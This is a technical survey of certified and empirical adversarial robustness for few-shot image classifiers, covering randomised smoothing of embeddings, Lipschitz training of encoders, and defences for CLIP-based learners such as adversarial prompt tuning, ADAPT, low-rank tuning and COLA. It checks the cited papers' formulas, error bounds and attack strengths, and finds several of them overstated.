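Randomised smoothing was first developed for ordinary classifiers, where it averages the class probabilities over many noisy copies of an image. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, average the embeddings instead, so the method also works when the classes change with every task. For an encoder f whose embeddings all have length 1, the smoothed embedding is

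g(x) = E[f(x + e)], with e drawn from N(0, σ²I)

They prove that

‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖, with L = √(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.80/σ

The proof looks at what happens when the image moves a tiny distance in some direction v of length 1. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the average changes only slightly. Its rate of change is

(1/σ²) · E[(e·v) f(x + e)]

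Since f always has length 1, this rate is at most E|e·v|/σ². Here e·v is the noise along a single direction, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Its average absolute value is about 0.80σ, so the rate is at most about 0.80/σ.

The bound doesn't depend on how erratic the encoder is or how many pixels the image has. Pautov and colleagues note that a more obvious proof would use the length of the whole noise vector, which grows with the size of the image. For a mini-ImageNet image, that proof would give an L of about 145/σ, roughly 180 times as large.

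More noise lowers L but also tends to shrink the margin, because heavily blurred or speckled images of different classes look more alike and their average embeddings move closer together. Doubling σ doubles the certified radius only if the margin stays the same. Pautov and colleagues therefore trained their encoder on a mixture of clean and noisy images.

### From margin to certified radius

Suppose σ is 1, the two prototypes nearest a query's smoothed embedding are 0.6 apart, and their squared distances from the embedding are 0.40 and 0.64. The margin is then (0.64 − 0.40)/(2 × 0.6) = 0.2, and the certified radius is 0.2/0.80 = 0.25. No image change with a Euclidean length below 0.25 can move the smoothed embedding closer to the second prototype than to the first.

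The margin formula printed by Pautov and colleagues has the squared distance between the prototypes in its denominator, but their proof gives the unsquared distance. In this example, the printed formula would give a margin of 0.33 and a radius of 0.42, both larger than the proof supports. If their code also used the printed formula, the reported radii are too large whenever the prototypes are less than 1 apart.

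The procedure also checks only the boundary with the second-nearest prototype, which isn't always the nearest boundary. In the earlier example with a third prototype at (−1.5, 0), it would give a margin of 1.75 when the true margin is 1. A sound certificate needs the smallest margin over all the other classes, which is easy to compute.

In 2025, Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, derived a larger radius from the same smoothed embedding. They project it onto the line through the two prototypes, which gives a score between 0 and 1 that equals 0.5 on the boundary. For prototypes of length 1, their radius is

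R = σ · Φ⁻¹((1 + m)/2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. The gain is small unless the margin is large:

| Margin | Radius from the Lipschitz bound | Radius from the newer formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| 0.2 | 0.251 | 0.253 |
| 0.5 | 0.627 | 0.674 |
| 0.9 | 1.128 | 1.645 |

*Certified radius for σ = 1.*

Korzh and colleagues treat speaker recognition as a few-shot task, with 1, 5 or 10 recordings of each enrolled person as the support set. They report higher certified accuracy than the 2022 method. Their procedure also considers only the two nearest prototypes, so it needs the same correction.

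### The sampling procedure

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so the certificate relies on a random sample. Pautov and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw two separate batches of noisy copies of the query, starting with 1,000 per batch, and average the embeddings in each to get ĝ₁ and ĝ₂.
2. For every prototype cₖ, compute (ĝ₁ − cₖ)·(ĝ₂ − cₖ) as an estimate of its squared distance from the smoothed embedding.
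3. Put a confidence interval around each estimate with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a bounded quantity is likely to be from its true value.
4. Accept the nearest prototype if its whole interval lies below all the others. Otherwise draw more samples, and abstain if 500,000 are not enough.
5. Set that class aside and find the second-nearest prototype in the same way.
6. Compute a lower confidence limit for the margin and divide it by L.

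Step 1 uses two independent batches because the random error in a single batch's average would bias the squared distance upward. With two batches, the errors cancel on average.

If each interval fails with probability α, Pautov and colleagues put the chance of a wrong certificate for K classes at

α + Kα − Kα²

For a 5-way task with α = 0.001, the formula gives an error probability of about 0.6%. However, it counts each interval only once, while the procedure recomputes the intervals whenever it draws more samples and stops as soon as they separate. Each recomputation adds another chance of error, so the stated probability may be too low, although Hoeffding's inequality is conservative enough that errors may be rarer in practice.

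The error bound also grows with the number of classes. Korzh and colleagues give it as 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1), which is again about 0.6% for five classes and α = 0.001. They enrolled more than 7,000 speakers in some tests, and the same α would then give a bound above 99.9%, which is too high to be useful. Keeping the bound below 1% would require an α of about one in a million.

The radius also depends on the number of noisy copies. With 2,000 copies and α = 0.001, the confidence limit of Korzh and colleagues lowers an estimated margin from 0.2 to about 0.11 and the radius for σ = 1 from 0.25 to 0.14. With 200,000 copies, the radius is 0.24.

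### Certified accuracy and cost

For queries, certified accuracy counts the correct predictions whose certified radius exceeds a given length. Pautov and colleagues measured it on 1-shot and 5-shot 5-way tasks from CUB, CIFAR-FS and mini-ImageNet, using 500 test images per dataset. Their learner was a prototypical network with a small four-block encoder and 512-dimensional embeddings.

The results appear as curves, without a table of values, but the theory limits how large the certified radius can be. In a one-shot task each prototype is a single embedding of length 1, so the margin can't exceed 1. With σ = 1, the certified radius is therefore at most 1.25, and certified accuracy must be zero at any larger radius. Even a query that lies exactly on its prototype, with the nearest other prototype at a right angle to it, has a radius of only 0.89.

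The procedure rarely failed to reach a decision. With α = 0.001, it abstained on 1.6% to 2.2% of one-shot queries and 1.2% to 3.4% of five-shot queries. Most images needed fewer than 10,000 noisy copies.

The computation is still heavy for a prototype classifier. Certifying a CUB image on a Tesla V100 graphics card took an average of 0.044 seconds with a sample size of 1,000, 0.51 seconds with 10,000 and 4.7 seconds with 100,000. An episode with 75 queries would take about three seconds at the smallest sample size and six minutes at the largest. This work is still necessary after testing because the certificate covers only the smoothed learner, not the original encoder run once on the query.

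The guarantee also assumes fixed prototypes, so it doesn't cover a tampered support set. Pautov and colleagues expect the method to extend to matching networks, which compare a query with individual support examples, but say that MAML would need new proofs.

### Training an encoder to stretch less

An encoder with a small Lipschitz constant of its own would need no noise at test time. In 2026, Khalid and Paaßen, in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, proposed a simple way to train one, and Khan and colleagues extended the work with stronger attacks and more measurements. For every training image x, the method creates a neighbour y by adding Gaussian noise, then applies the penalty

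max(0, ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²)

The penalty is zero if the encoder stretches the distance between the two images by no more than the target L. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus the penalty multiplied by a weight λ. Computing the penalty requires only one extra pass through the encoder per batch, which is far less computation than adversarial training requires.

After training the encoder, Khan and colleagues freeze it and fit a prototype head called generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ). The head stores one prototype per class as an image, which starts as a random training example. Training the head adjusts the image's pixels so that its embedding becomes a better reference point for the class.

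The certificate would then follow from two distances. Suppose a query's embedding is 0.010 from the correct prototype and 0.030 from the nearest wrong one. The hypothesis margin is half the difference between these distances, or 0.010. If the encoder's Lipschitz constant is 0.032, the target Khan and colleagues chose, the certified radius is 0.010/0.032, or about 0.31. If the true constant is 0.2, the radius falls to 0.05.

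The training penalty doesn't establish which constant is correct. Khan and colleagues checked how often random pairs of neighbours broke the target of 0.032:

| Dataset | Weight λ | Pairs over the target | Mean stretch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
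| Imagenette | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
| Imagenette | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

Raising the weight reduced the violations but never eliminated them, and on Imagenette it cut accuracy by more than half. These figures also cover only random directions. Khan and colleagues therefore call their robustness empirical and report no certified accuracy for their models. A certificate would need a bound that holds for every pair of images, for example by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input and multiplying the limits together.

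Under attack, the method worked best on MNIST. With a weight of 10, the prototype model with Lipschitz training kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD when each pixel could change by 20% of the brightness range, while every model without the training fell to almost zero. Its clean accuracy was 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% it reached without the training.

Results were less encouraging on the colour datasets, where clean accuracy fell from 79.2% to 76.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.4% to 67.2% on Imagenette. Khan and colleagues also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest change that alters a prediction. Lipschitz training nearly doubled the average length needed on MNIST, from 1.57 to 2.93, but didn't change it on CIFAR-10, where it stayed at 0.194. On Imagenette it rose from 0.387 to 0.414, which was within the variation between runs. PGD used only one random start, so the accuracies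 under attack may be too high.

The earlier experiments by Khalid and Paaßen are harder to rely on. They set L to 1 and used only the one-step FGSM attack. Khan and colleagues later found that a target above about 0.7 had almost no effect, because ordinary training already kept the stretch of random pairs below it. They also disclose that in preliminary experiments with L = 1 they mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss under attack, which misdirected the attack and made the model look much more robust than it was. They don't say whether the error affected the published results.

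Neither paper tests few-shot learning, because the encoders and prototypes were trained on thousands of images of the same ten classes used in the test. A Lipschitz bound proved for all images would carry over to new classes, since it doesn't involve labels, but a penalty checked only around training images might not. Margins could also be smaller when a prototype is computed from one or five examples. Of the two approaches, only smoothing has been used to certify predictions on few-shot tasks.

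### Euclidean and per-pixel budgets

These certificates limit the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the image change, while most attacks on few-shot learners limit each colour value separately (ℓ∞). If an attacker changes all D values by ε, the length of the change is ε√D. An ℓ2 radius r therefore covers every per-pixel attack only up to

ε = r/√D

A mini-ImageNet image has 21,168 colour values, so changing each one by the same amount gives a perturbation whose length is about 145.5 times that amount (the square root of 21,168). If colour values run from 0 to 1, the radius of 0.25 in the example above covers a per-pixel budget of 0.0017, or 0.44 brightness levels. An ordinary image file can't store so small a change, because its values move in steps of one level. The usual budget of 8 levels allows a perturbation of length up to 4.56, about 18 times the certified radius.

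If an attacker changes only one colour value, the same certificate covers a change of nearly 64 levels.

A small certified radius leaves open whether the model fails at 8/255. Adding more noise can't easily extend the certificate to the full budget. Because the margin is at most 1, the Lipschitz bound would cover that budget only with a σ of at least 3.6, which is several times the entire brightness range and would obscure any photograph.

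Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, but only for the same model and the same kind of budget. The PGD scores of adversarially trained learners at 8/255 therefore do not bound certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, or vice versa.

Pautov and colleagues attacked their smoothed learner with ℓ2 budgets, passing gradients through the average of the noisy copies. Accuracy under attack stayed well above certified accuracy, though 20-step PGD lowered it more than FGSM did, especially with larger budgets. Both attacks could probably have been stronger. They followed the sign of the gradient, which wastes some of an ℓ2 budget. Each PGD step was also only a twentieth of the budget, so the attack could use the full budget only if every step went in the same direction. The gap might narrow with a better attack, which would lower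 accuracy under attack, or with a tighter proof, which would raise certified accuracy.

A valid certificate for a query cannot exceed the length of any attack that succeeds on it. The Carlini–Wagner results show how low this limit can be for an encoder trained on a penalty alone. On CIFAR-10, the average successful change had a length of 0.194, equivalent to changing each of the image's 3,072 values by 0.9 brightness levels.

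Another option is to measure the attacker's budget in feature space, which removes the need to bound the encoder's stretch. Khan and colleagues cite Voráček and Hein, who did this with LPIPS, a distance between images computed from a network's features. Their prototype classifier reached 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The guarantee covers images within a set LPIPS distance of the original, and an attacker with a per-pixel budget may be able to produce images beyond that distance.

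## Few-shot learners built on image-text models

Robust training and certificates both assume that the defender can choose or retrain the encoder. Many few-shot learners now start from a public image-text model such as CLIP and train only a small part of it, or nothing at all. A defence can then change only the class names, a few added parameters or the finished embeddings.

### Class names as prototypes

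CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on about 400 million images with captions. Training pulled each image towards its own caption, so both kinds of embedding share one space. To set up a classifier, the user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for every class k, and the text encoder turns it into an embedding tₖ. For an image x with embedding f(x), the probability of class k is

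p(k) = exp(α cos(f(x), tₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(α cos(f(x), tⱼ))

where α is a fixed scale factor. If all embeddings have length 1, the phrase with the highest cosine similarity is also the nearest, because ‖f(x) − tₖ‖² = 2 − 2f(x)·tₖ. CLIP is therefore a prototype classifier whose prototypes come from text, and it can classify images without any labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

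The margin formula still applies. Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "dog" and 0.25 with "cat", and the similarity between the two words is 0.80. The words' embeddings are then about 0.63 apart, so the margin is 0.05/0.63, or about 0.08. Turning the image's embedding by less than 5° is enough to change the prediction.

Attackers can easily produce such a turn. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports that ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255, a single brightness level, reduced CLIP's accuracy from 87.4% to 1.0% on pet breeds and from 52.0% to 0.0% on car models.

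### What few-shot adaptation changes

A few labelled examples can improve CLIP's accuracy on a new task in several ways:

- Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors that training can adjust. The class name follows them as before, and both encoders stay frozen.
- Adapters are small trainable modules added to the frozen model.
- LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds the product BA of its two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix W. If W is 768 by 768 and the correction has rank 2, training adjusts 3,072 numbers instead of 589,824.

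A learned text prompt moves only the class prototypes. Each image, attacked or not, gets the same embedding as before, so an attacker with the same budget can reach the same points. Training the prompt can move the class boundaries away from some of those points. But if a one-level change can push an embedding far past the neighbouring classes, a small shift of the prototypes won't keep it in the correct class. Adaptation can reduce how far the embedding moves only by changing what the image encoder computes.

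### Adversarial prompt tuning

Adversarial prompt tuning uses the few labelled images for adversarial training of the prompt vectors v alone:

minimise E[ max L(x + δ, t(v), y) ] over v

APT, a 2024 method, does this for the text prompt.

Much of the later work builds on FAP (few-shot adversarial prompt learning), which Zhou, Xia and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024. FAP also inserts learned vectors into the image encoder, so the image embeddings can change even though the encoder's weights don't. Its loss keeps the similarities between images and class phrases consistent under attack, but encourages the clean and attacked versions of an image to have different features.

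*Learning What Not to Learn* compares such methods on 11 datasets with a budget of 4/255. All of them start from TeCoA, a version of CLIP whose image encoder had already been trained on attacked images. The paper combines clean accuracy a and robust accuracy b in a harmonic mean:

H = 2ab/(a + b)

This score stays close to the lower of the two accuracies. With 60% clean and 20% robust accuracy, H is 30%, while the ordinary average is 40%.

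Tuning on one example per class helps little. TeCoA with handwritten phrases and no tuning has an average H of 16.3%, and the four tuning methods raise it by only one to four points. APT's robust accuracy is about one point higher than with the handwritten phrases. With 16 examples per class, all four methods have an average H above 28%, so the number of examples matters far more than the choice of method.

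### ADAPT and the classes left out of tuning

CLIP's main attraction is that a user can add a class by typing its name, so a tuned prompt should also work for classes it wasn't tuned on. To test this, *Learning What Not to Learn* splits each dataset into seen classes, with 16 examples each for tuning, and new classes. While APT trained on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, its loss under attack stayed stable on the seen classes but kept rising on the new ones. The paper calls this "robust generalization overfitting" and attributes it to shortcuts, features that resist attack on the seen classes but don't transfer to new ones.

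In a toy example, each image has two features, one for its meaning and one that acts as a shortcut. The two seen classes have their centres at (1.5, 3) and (−1.5, −3), so the shortcut separates them more widely than the meaning does. A classifier that weights the features in proportion to these distances computes 1.5 × meaning + 3 × shortcut. The new classes reverse the shortcut, so the first centre moves to (1.5, −3). Its score is 2.25 − 9 = −6.75, which puts it in the wrong class. A classifier that used only the first feature would get both pairs right, though with a smaller margin on the seen classes.

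ADAPT, the method that the paper proposes, trains decoy prompts to learn the shortcuts so that the real prompt can avoid them. One training step works as follows:

1. Run three steps of PGD on the images to fool the real prompt.
2. Pick one of two decoy prompts at random. Update it to classify the attacked images correctly, while pushing its class embeddings away from those of the handwritten phrases.
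3. Update the real prompt to classify the same images correctly. One penalty keeps its class embeddings close to the handwritten ones, and another keeps its average embedding at a right angle to the decoy's.

After training, the learner discards the decoys, so classification takes no longer than with APT. A second version also learns vectors for the image encoder, as FAP does. The table's last column gives the harmonic mean of the four accuracies in each row.

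| Method | Seen classes, clean / attacked | New classes, clean / attacked | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten phrases, no tuning | 44.5 / 14.6% | 42.2 / 16.1% | 22.7% |
| APT | 58.6 / 27.4% | 30.1 / 11.0% | 22.5% |
| ADAPT | 60.0 / 27.5% | 39.0 / 15.7% | 28.1% |
| FAP | 58.0 / 28.0% | 39.8 / 16.2% | 28.6% |
| ADAPT with image prompts | 56.8 / 28.5% | 41.4 / 17.8% | 30.1% |

*Averages over 11 datasets, under 100-step PGD with a budget of 4/255.*

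ADAPT clearly improves on APT for new classes, but the handwritten phrases do slightly better on both measures. Only the version with image prompts beats them under attack, by 1.6 points. ADAPT mostly prevents damage that tuning would otherwise cause. Much of the improvement over APT comes from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. Without it, the average gain in robust accuracy on new classes falls from 4.7 to 3.0 points.

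The overfitting may not be specific to robustness. Clean accuracy on new classes was 12 points lower with APT than with handwritten phrases, but the share of correct answers that survived attack was almost the same, at 36% and 38%. Most of the accuracy that APT loses under attack, compared with handwritten phrases, therefore comes from mistakes it makes even without an attack. The toy classifier also gets the new classes wrong without any attack.

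In ADAPT, the decoys matter less than keeping the prompt close to the handwritten phrases. Removing the penalty that keeps it close lowers the combined score from 28.1% to 24.6%. Removing the right-angle penalty, which is the only way the decoys can influence the real prompt, lowers it only to 25.7%.

The paper also proves a bound on ADAPT's error for new classes. The proof assumes that the handwritten phrases already classify most of the images correctly, with some margin. Under attack, they classified only 16% of new-class images correctly, so the bound has little relevance to these experiments.

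A larger encoder made a much bigger difference than a better prompt. With TeCoA's ViT-L/14, handwritten prompts reached 54.1% clean and 40.0% robust accuracy on new classes, averaged over ten datasets. ADAPT reached 50.3% and 38.0%.

ADAPT's result with OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, is harder to reconcile with the geometry. It kept 35.6% accuracy on seen classes at 4/255. The paper describes this encoder's pretraining but doesn't mention adversarial training. If the encoder had none, a text prompt alone gave a fragile encoder substantial robustness, and the result needs an independent check.

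### Stronger attacks on ADAPT

A tuned text prompt adds only a new set of class embeddings at test time. PGD with full access already accounts for these, so the main concern is whether the attack is strong enough. *Learning What Not to Learn* therefore also reports AutoAttack results for ten of the datasets. The printed averages appear to divide the sum of ten results by 11, because they match the per-dataset results only on that assumption. The table corrects this.

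| Method | New classes, PGD | New classes, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten phrases | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| APT | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| ADAPT | 15.9% | 13.8% |
| FAP | 16.5% | 13.4% |
| ADAPT with image prompts | 18.1% | 15.2% |

AutoAttack lowered every score by one to three points and left the handwritten phrases ahead of all but one method.

The paper also tests an adaptive attack that uses the discarded decoys. For each image, the attack picks the three wrong classes that compete most strongly with the right one and best match the decoys' shortcuts. It then runs PGD towards each and keeps the most damaging result. This reduced ADAPT's robust accuracy from 27.5% to 23.6% on seen classes and from 15.7% to 13.7% on new ones. The new-class result is close to AutoAttack's, so knowing the decoys seems to help an attacker little. Running the same attack with classes chosen without the decoys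 would show how much the decoys contribute.

### Stabilising attribution maps

An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's decision. In 2026, Feng, Wu and colleagues, in *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution*, reported that an attack on the image alone shifts the map for the text as well. Their maps combine what the encoder attends to with what affects the result. For image patch i, the score is

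Aᵢ = Σ w_c λᵢ vᵢ_c, summed over the feature channels c

Here λᵢ measures how closely the patch matches the last layer's query, vᵢ_c is the patch's value in channel c, and w_c is the gradient of the image-text similarity with respect to that channel.

The attack shifts the text map by changing the gradient, while the text and its embedding stay the same. For embeddings of length 1, the similarity between the image embedding f(x) and the text embedding t is f(x)·t, and its gradient with respect to t is f(x). When the attack moves the image embedding, the gradient on the text side therefore moves too. Feng and colleagues suggest that the disturbance travels through the gradients in this way, which would mean that both maps shift because the image embedding moved.

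CBA-FAPT learns prompts for both encoders and penalises differences between the maps of clean and attacked images. The next table shows results as the parts of its loss are added one at a time. The model is tuned on 16 examples of each seen class. Both training and the 100-step PGD test use ℓ∞ attacks, and the training budget is 1/255.

| Loss | Seen classes, clean / attacked | New classes, clean / attacked |
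|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | 60.4 / 30.7% | 46.2 / 20.3% |
| Adding clean images | 69.1 / 35.7% | 51.7 / 23.4% |
| Adding the image maps | 69.3 / 36.5% | 53.4 / 24.2% |
| Adding the text maps (CBA-FAPT) | 70.7 / 38.2% | 55.7 / 25.4% |
| FAP, for comparison | 70.5 / 38.1% | 49.6 / 21.9% |

Training on clean images as well as attacked ones improved results more than the maps did, though the maps also helped, particularly with new classes. When Feng and colleagues tuned on ImageNet and tested across all 11 datasets, CBA-FAPT's advantage over FAP was smaller, at 49.7% to 47.8% on clean images and 24.7% to 24.2% under attack. They also found that FAP did very badly with one or two examples per class, and its robust accuracy on the flowers dataset dropped almost to zero, while CBA-FAPT did better.

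They report only PGD attacks. The penalty acts partly on gradients, so a useful further test would be AutoAttack, which has four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients.

FAP's scores differ widely between the two 2026 papers, most likely because the papers started from different encoders. *Learning What Not to Learn* also tested FAP with 16 examples per class, a ViT-B/32 encoder and a budget of 1/255. It found 57.3% robust accuracy on seen classes and 43.3% on new ones, compared with 38.1% and 21.9% in the table above. Its encoder had already been adversarially trained, whereas Feng and colleagues appear to start from ordinary CLIP. With handwritten phrases and no tuning, the adversarially trained encoder reached 41.6% on new classes, compared with 25.4% for the tuned CBA-FAPT.

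### Low-rank adversarial tuning

LoRA can change the image encoder itself without retraining all of its weights. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* adds rank-2 corrections to the weight matrices in both of CLIP's encoders and trains them on attacked images. Each training step updates the perturbation one to ten times, then updates the corrections. The table gives ImageNet results with ten updates.

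| Examples per class | Ordinary LoRA, clean / attacked | Adversarial LoRA, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 / 4.7% | 42.9 / 22.4% |
| 4 | 71.5 / 5.1% | 65.9 / 45.1% |
| 16 | 73.4 / 5.5% | 67.0 / 57.6% |

*ViT-B/16 encoder, under 20-step PGD with ε = 2, presumably in brightness levels.*

Ordinary LoRA leaves the model almost as fragile with 16 examples per class as with one. Adversarial LoRA improves with each increase in the number of examples, and most of the recovery in clean accuracy comes between one and four. The jump is even larger on the flowers dataset, where going from one example to four raises clean accuracy from 54.0% to 89.4% and robust accuracy from 10.8% to 77.8%.

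These scores are much higher than those for prompt tuning, but the encoder is different and the budget is half the 4/255 used in the main ADAPT experiments. The paper's two attacks aren't comparable with each other either, because FGSM has a budget of 10 and PGD only 2. This difference explains why robust accuracy on pets with four examples per class was lower under FGSM (71.7%) than under PGD (82.0%).

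The training attack may also be weaker than it looks. As written, the algorithm averages the gradient over a batch and keeps one universal perturbation for all the images, whereas a test attacker can tailor the perturbation to each image. The paper proves that training converges to a point where the loss is nearly flat, but this doesn't guarantee any level of robust accuracy. The proof also assumes that the loss has a single, well-rounded peak as the perturbation varies, an assumption deep networks don't generally satisfy. Running AutoAttack on each tuned model would give a better estimate of its robustness.

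### Projecting onto the text subspace

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, train nothing and correct the image embedding instead. Their method, COLA, is for zero-shot classification, though a few-shot learner could use the same correction. It works as follows:

1. Have a language model write several descriptions of each class, and embed them all. Find the C directions that capture most of these text embeddings, and put them in the columns of a matrix U.
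2. Make several copies of the image by random cropping, flipping and resizing, and embed each copy.
3. Project every image embedding z onto the subspace that U spans: Π(z) = UUᵀz.
4. For each class, find the cheapest way to match the set of image copies to the set of descriptions, where a pair costs 1 minus its cosine similarity. This is an optimal transport problem. Predict the class with the lowest total cost.

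With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, COLA raised accuracy on attacked images from 1.0% to 77.2% for pets, from 0.0% to 35.4% for cars and from 1.1% to 50.0% for ImageNet. Clean accuracy rose slightly in all three cases. On ImageNet and its variants, Zhu and colleagues highlight an average gain of 6.7 points over TTC, a rival method that adds a counter-perturbation to the image. That figure averages clean and attacked accuracy, and the gain on attacked images alone is 7.7 points.

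They argue that an attack pushes the image embedding out of the text subspace and that the projection removes this part of the change. But CLIP's prediction never depended on that part. If a text embedding t lies in the subspace, then

t·Π(z) = t·z

so projecting a single embedding onto the full span of the text leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged. Suppose two class phrases have the embeddings (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and an image lies at (0.5, 0.4, 0.77). Changing the third number alone can't affect which phrase is closer. To change the prediction, an attacker has to alter the first two numbers, and the projection keeps those. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and an embedding of 512 numbers, the text may span the whole space, in which case a full projection does nothing at all.

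COLA's gain must therefore come from something else. One possible source is the step that keeps only C directions, which discards the finer differences between class descriptions. If this step produces the gain, the attack was exploiting those differences, inside the text subspace. The gain could also come from the random copies, since cropping and resizing may weaken a perturbation much as the shifted copies did in Khan and Krawczyk's defence. In that case, COLA's success is little evidence of where the perturbation lies in the embedding space. Varying C while using a single copy of the image would help to distinguish these explanations.

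The mathematical argument by Zhu and colleagues is inconclusive because it assumes that projecting an attacked embedding onto the text subspace gives the clean embedding plus the part of the perturbation inside that subspace. This is true only if the clean embedding lies within the text subspace. Their own plots show clean image and text embeddings in two separate clusters.

Unlike a tuned prompt, COLA adds several steps between the encoder and the prediction. An attack computed on plain CLIP doesn't account for these steps, so it is only a transfer attack on the defended model. An adaptive attack looks feasible, because the projection is linear and a smooth approximation could replace the matching step. Zhu and colleagues themselves note that other test-time defences often fail under adaptive attacks.

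Fu and Zhang conclude from their comparison that training-free defences such as COLA are more robust than adversarial fine-tuning. TeCoA, an adversarially fine-tuned model, kept 38.4% accuracy on attacked images of pets, about half of COLA's score. But TeCoA's defence is the encoder itself, so PGD on that encoder attacks the whole defence. COLA adds steps to the encoder, so the comparison is fair only if the attack on COLA also covered those steps.
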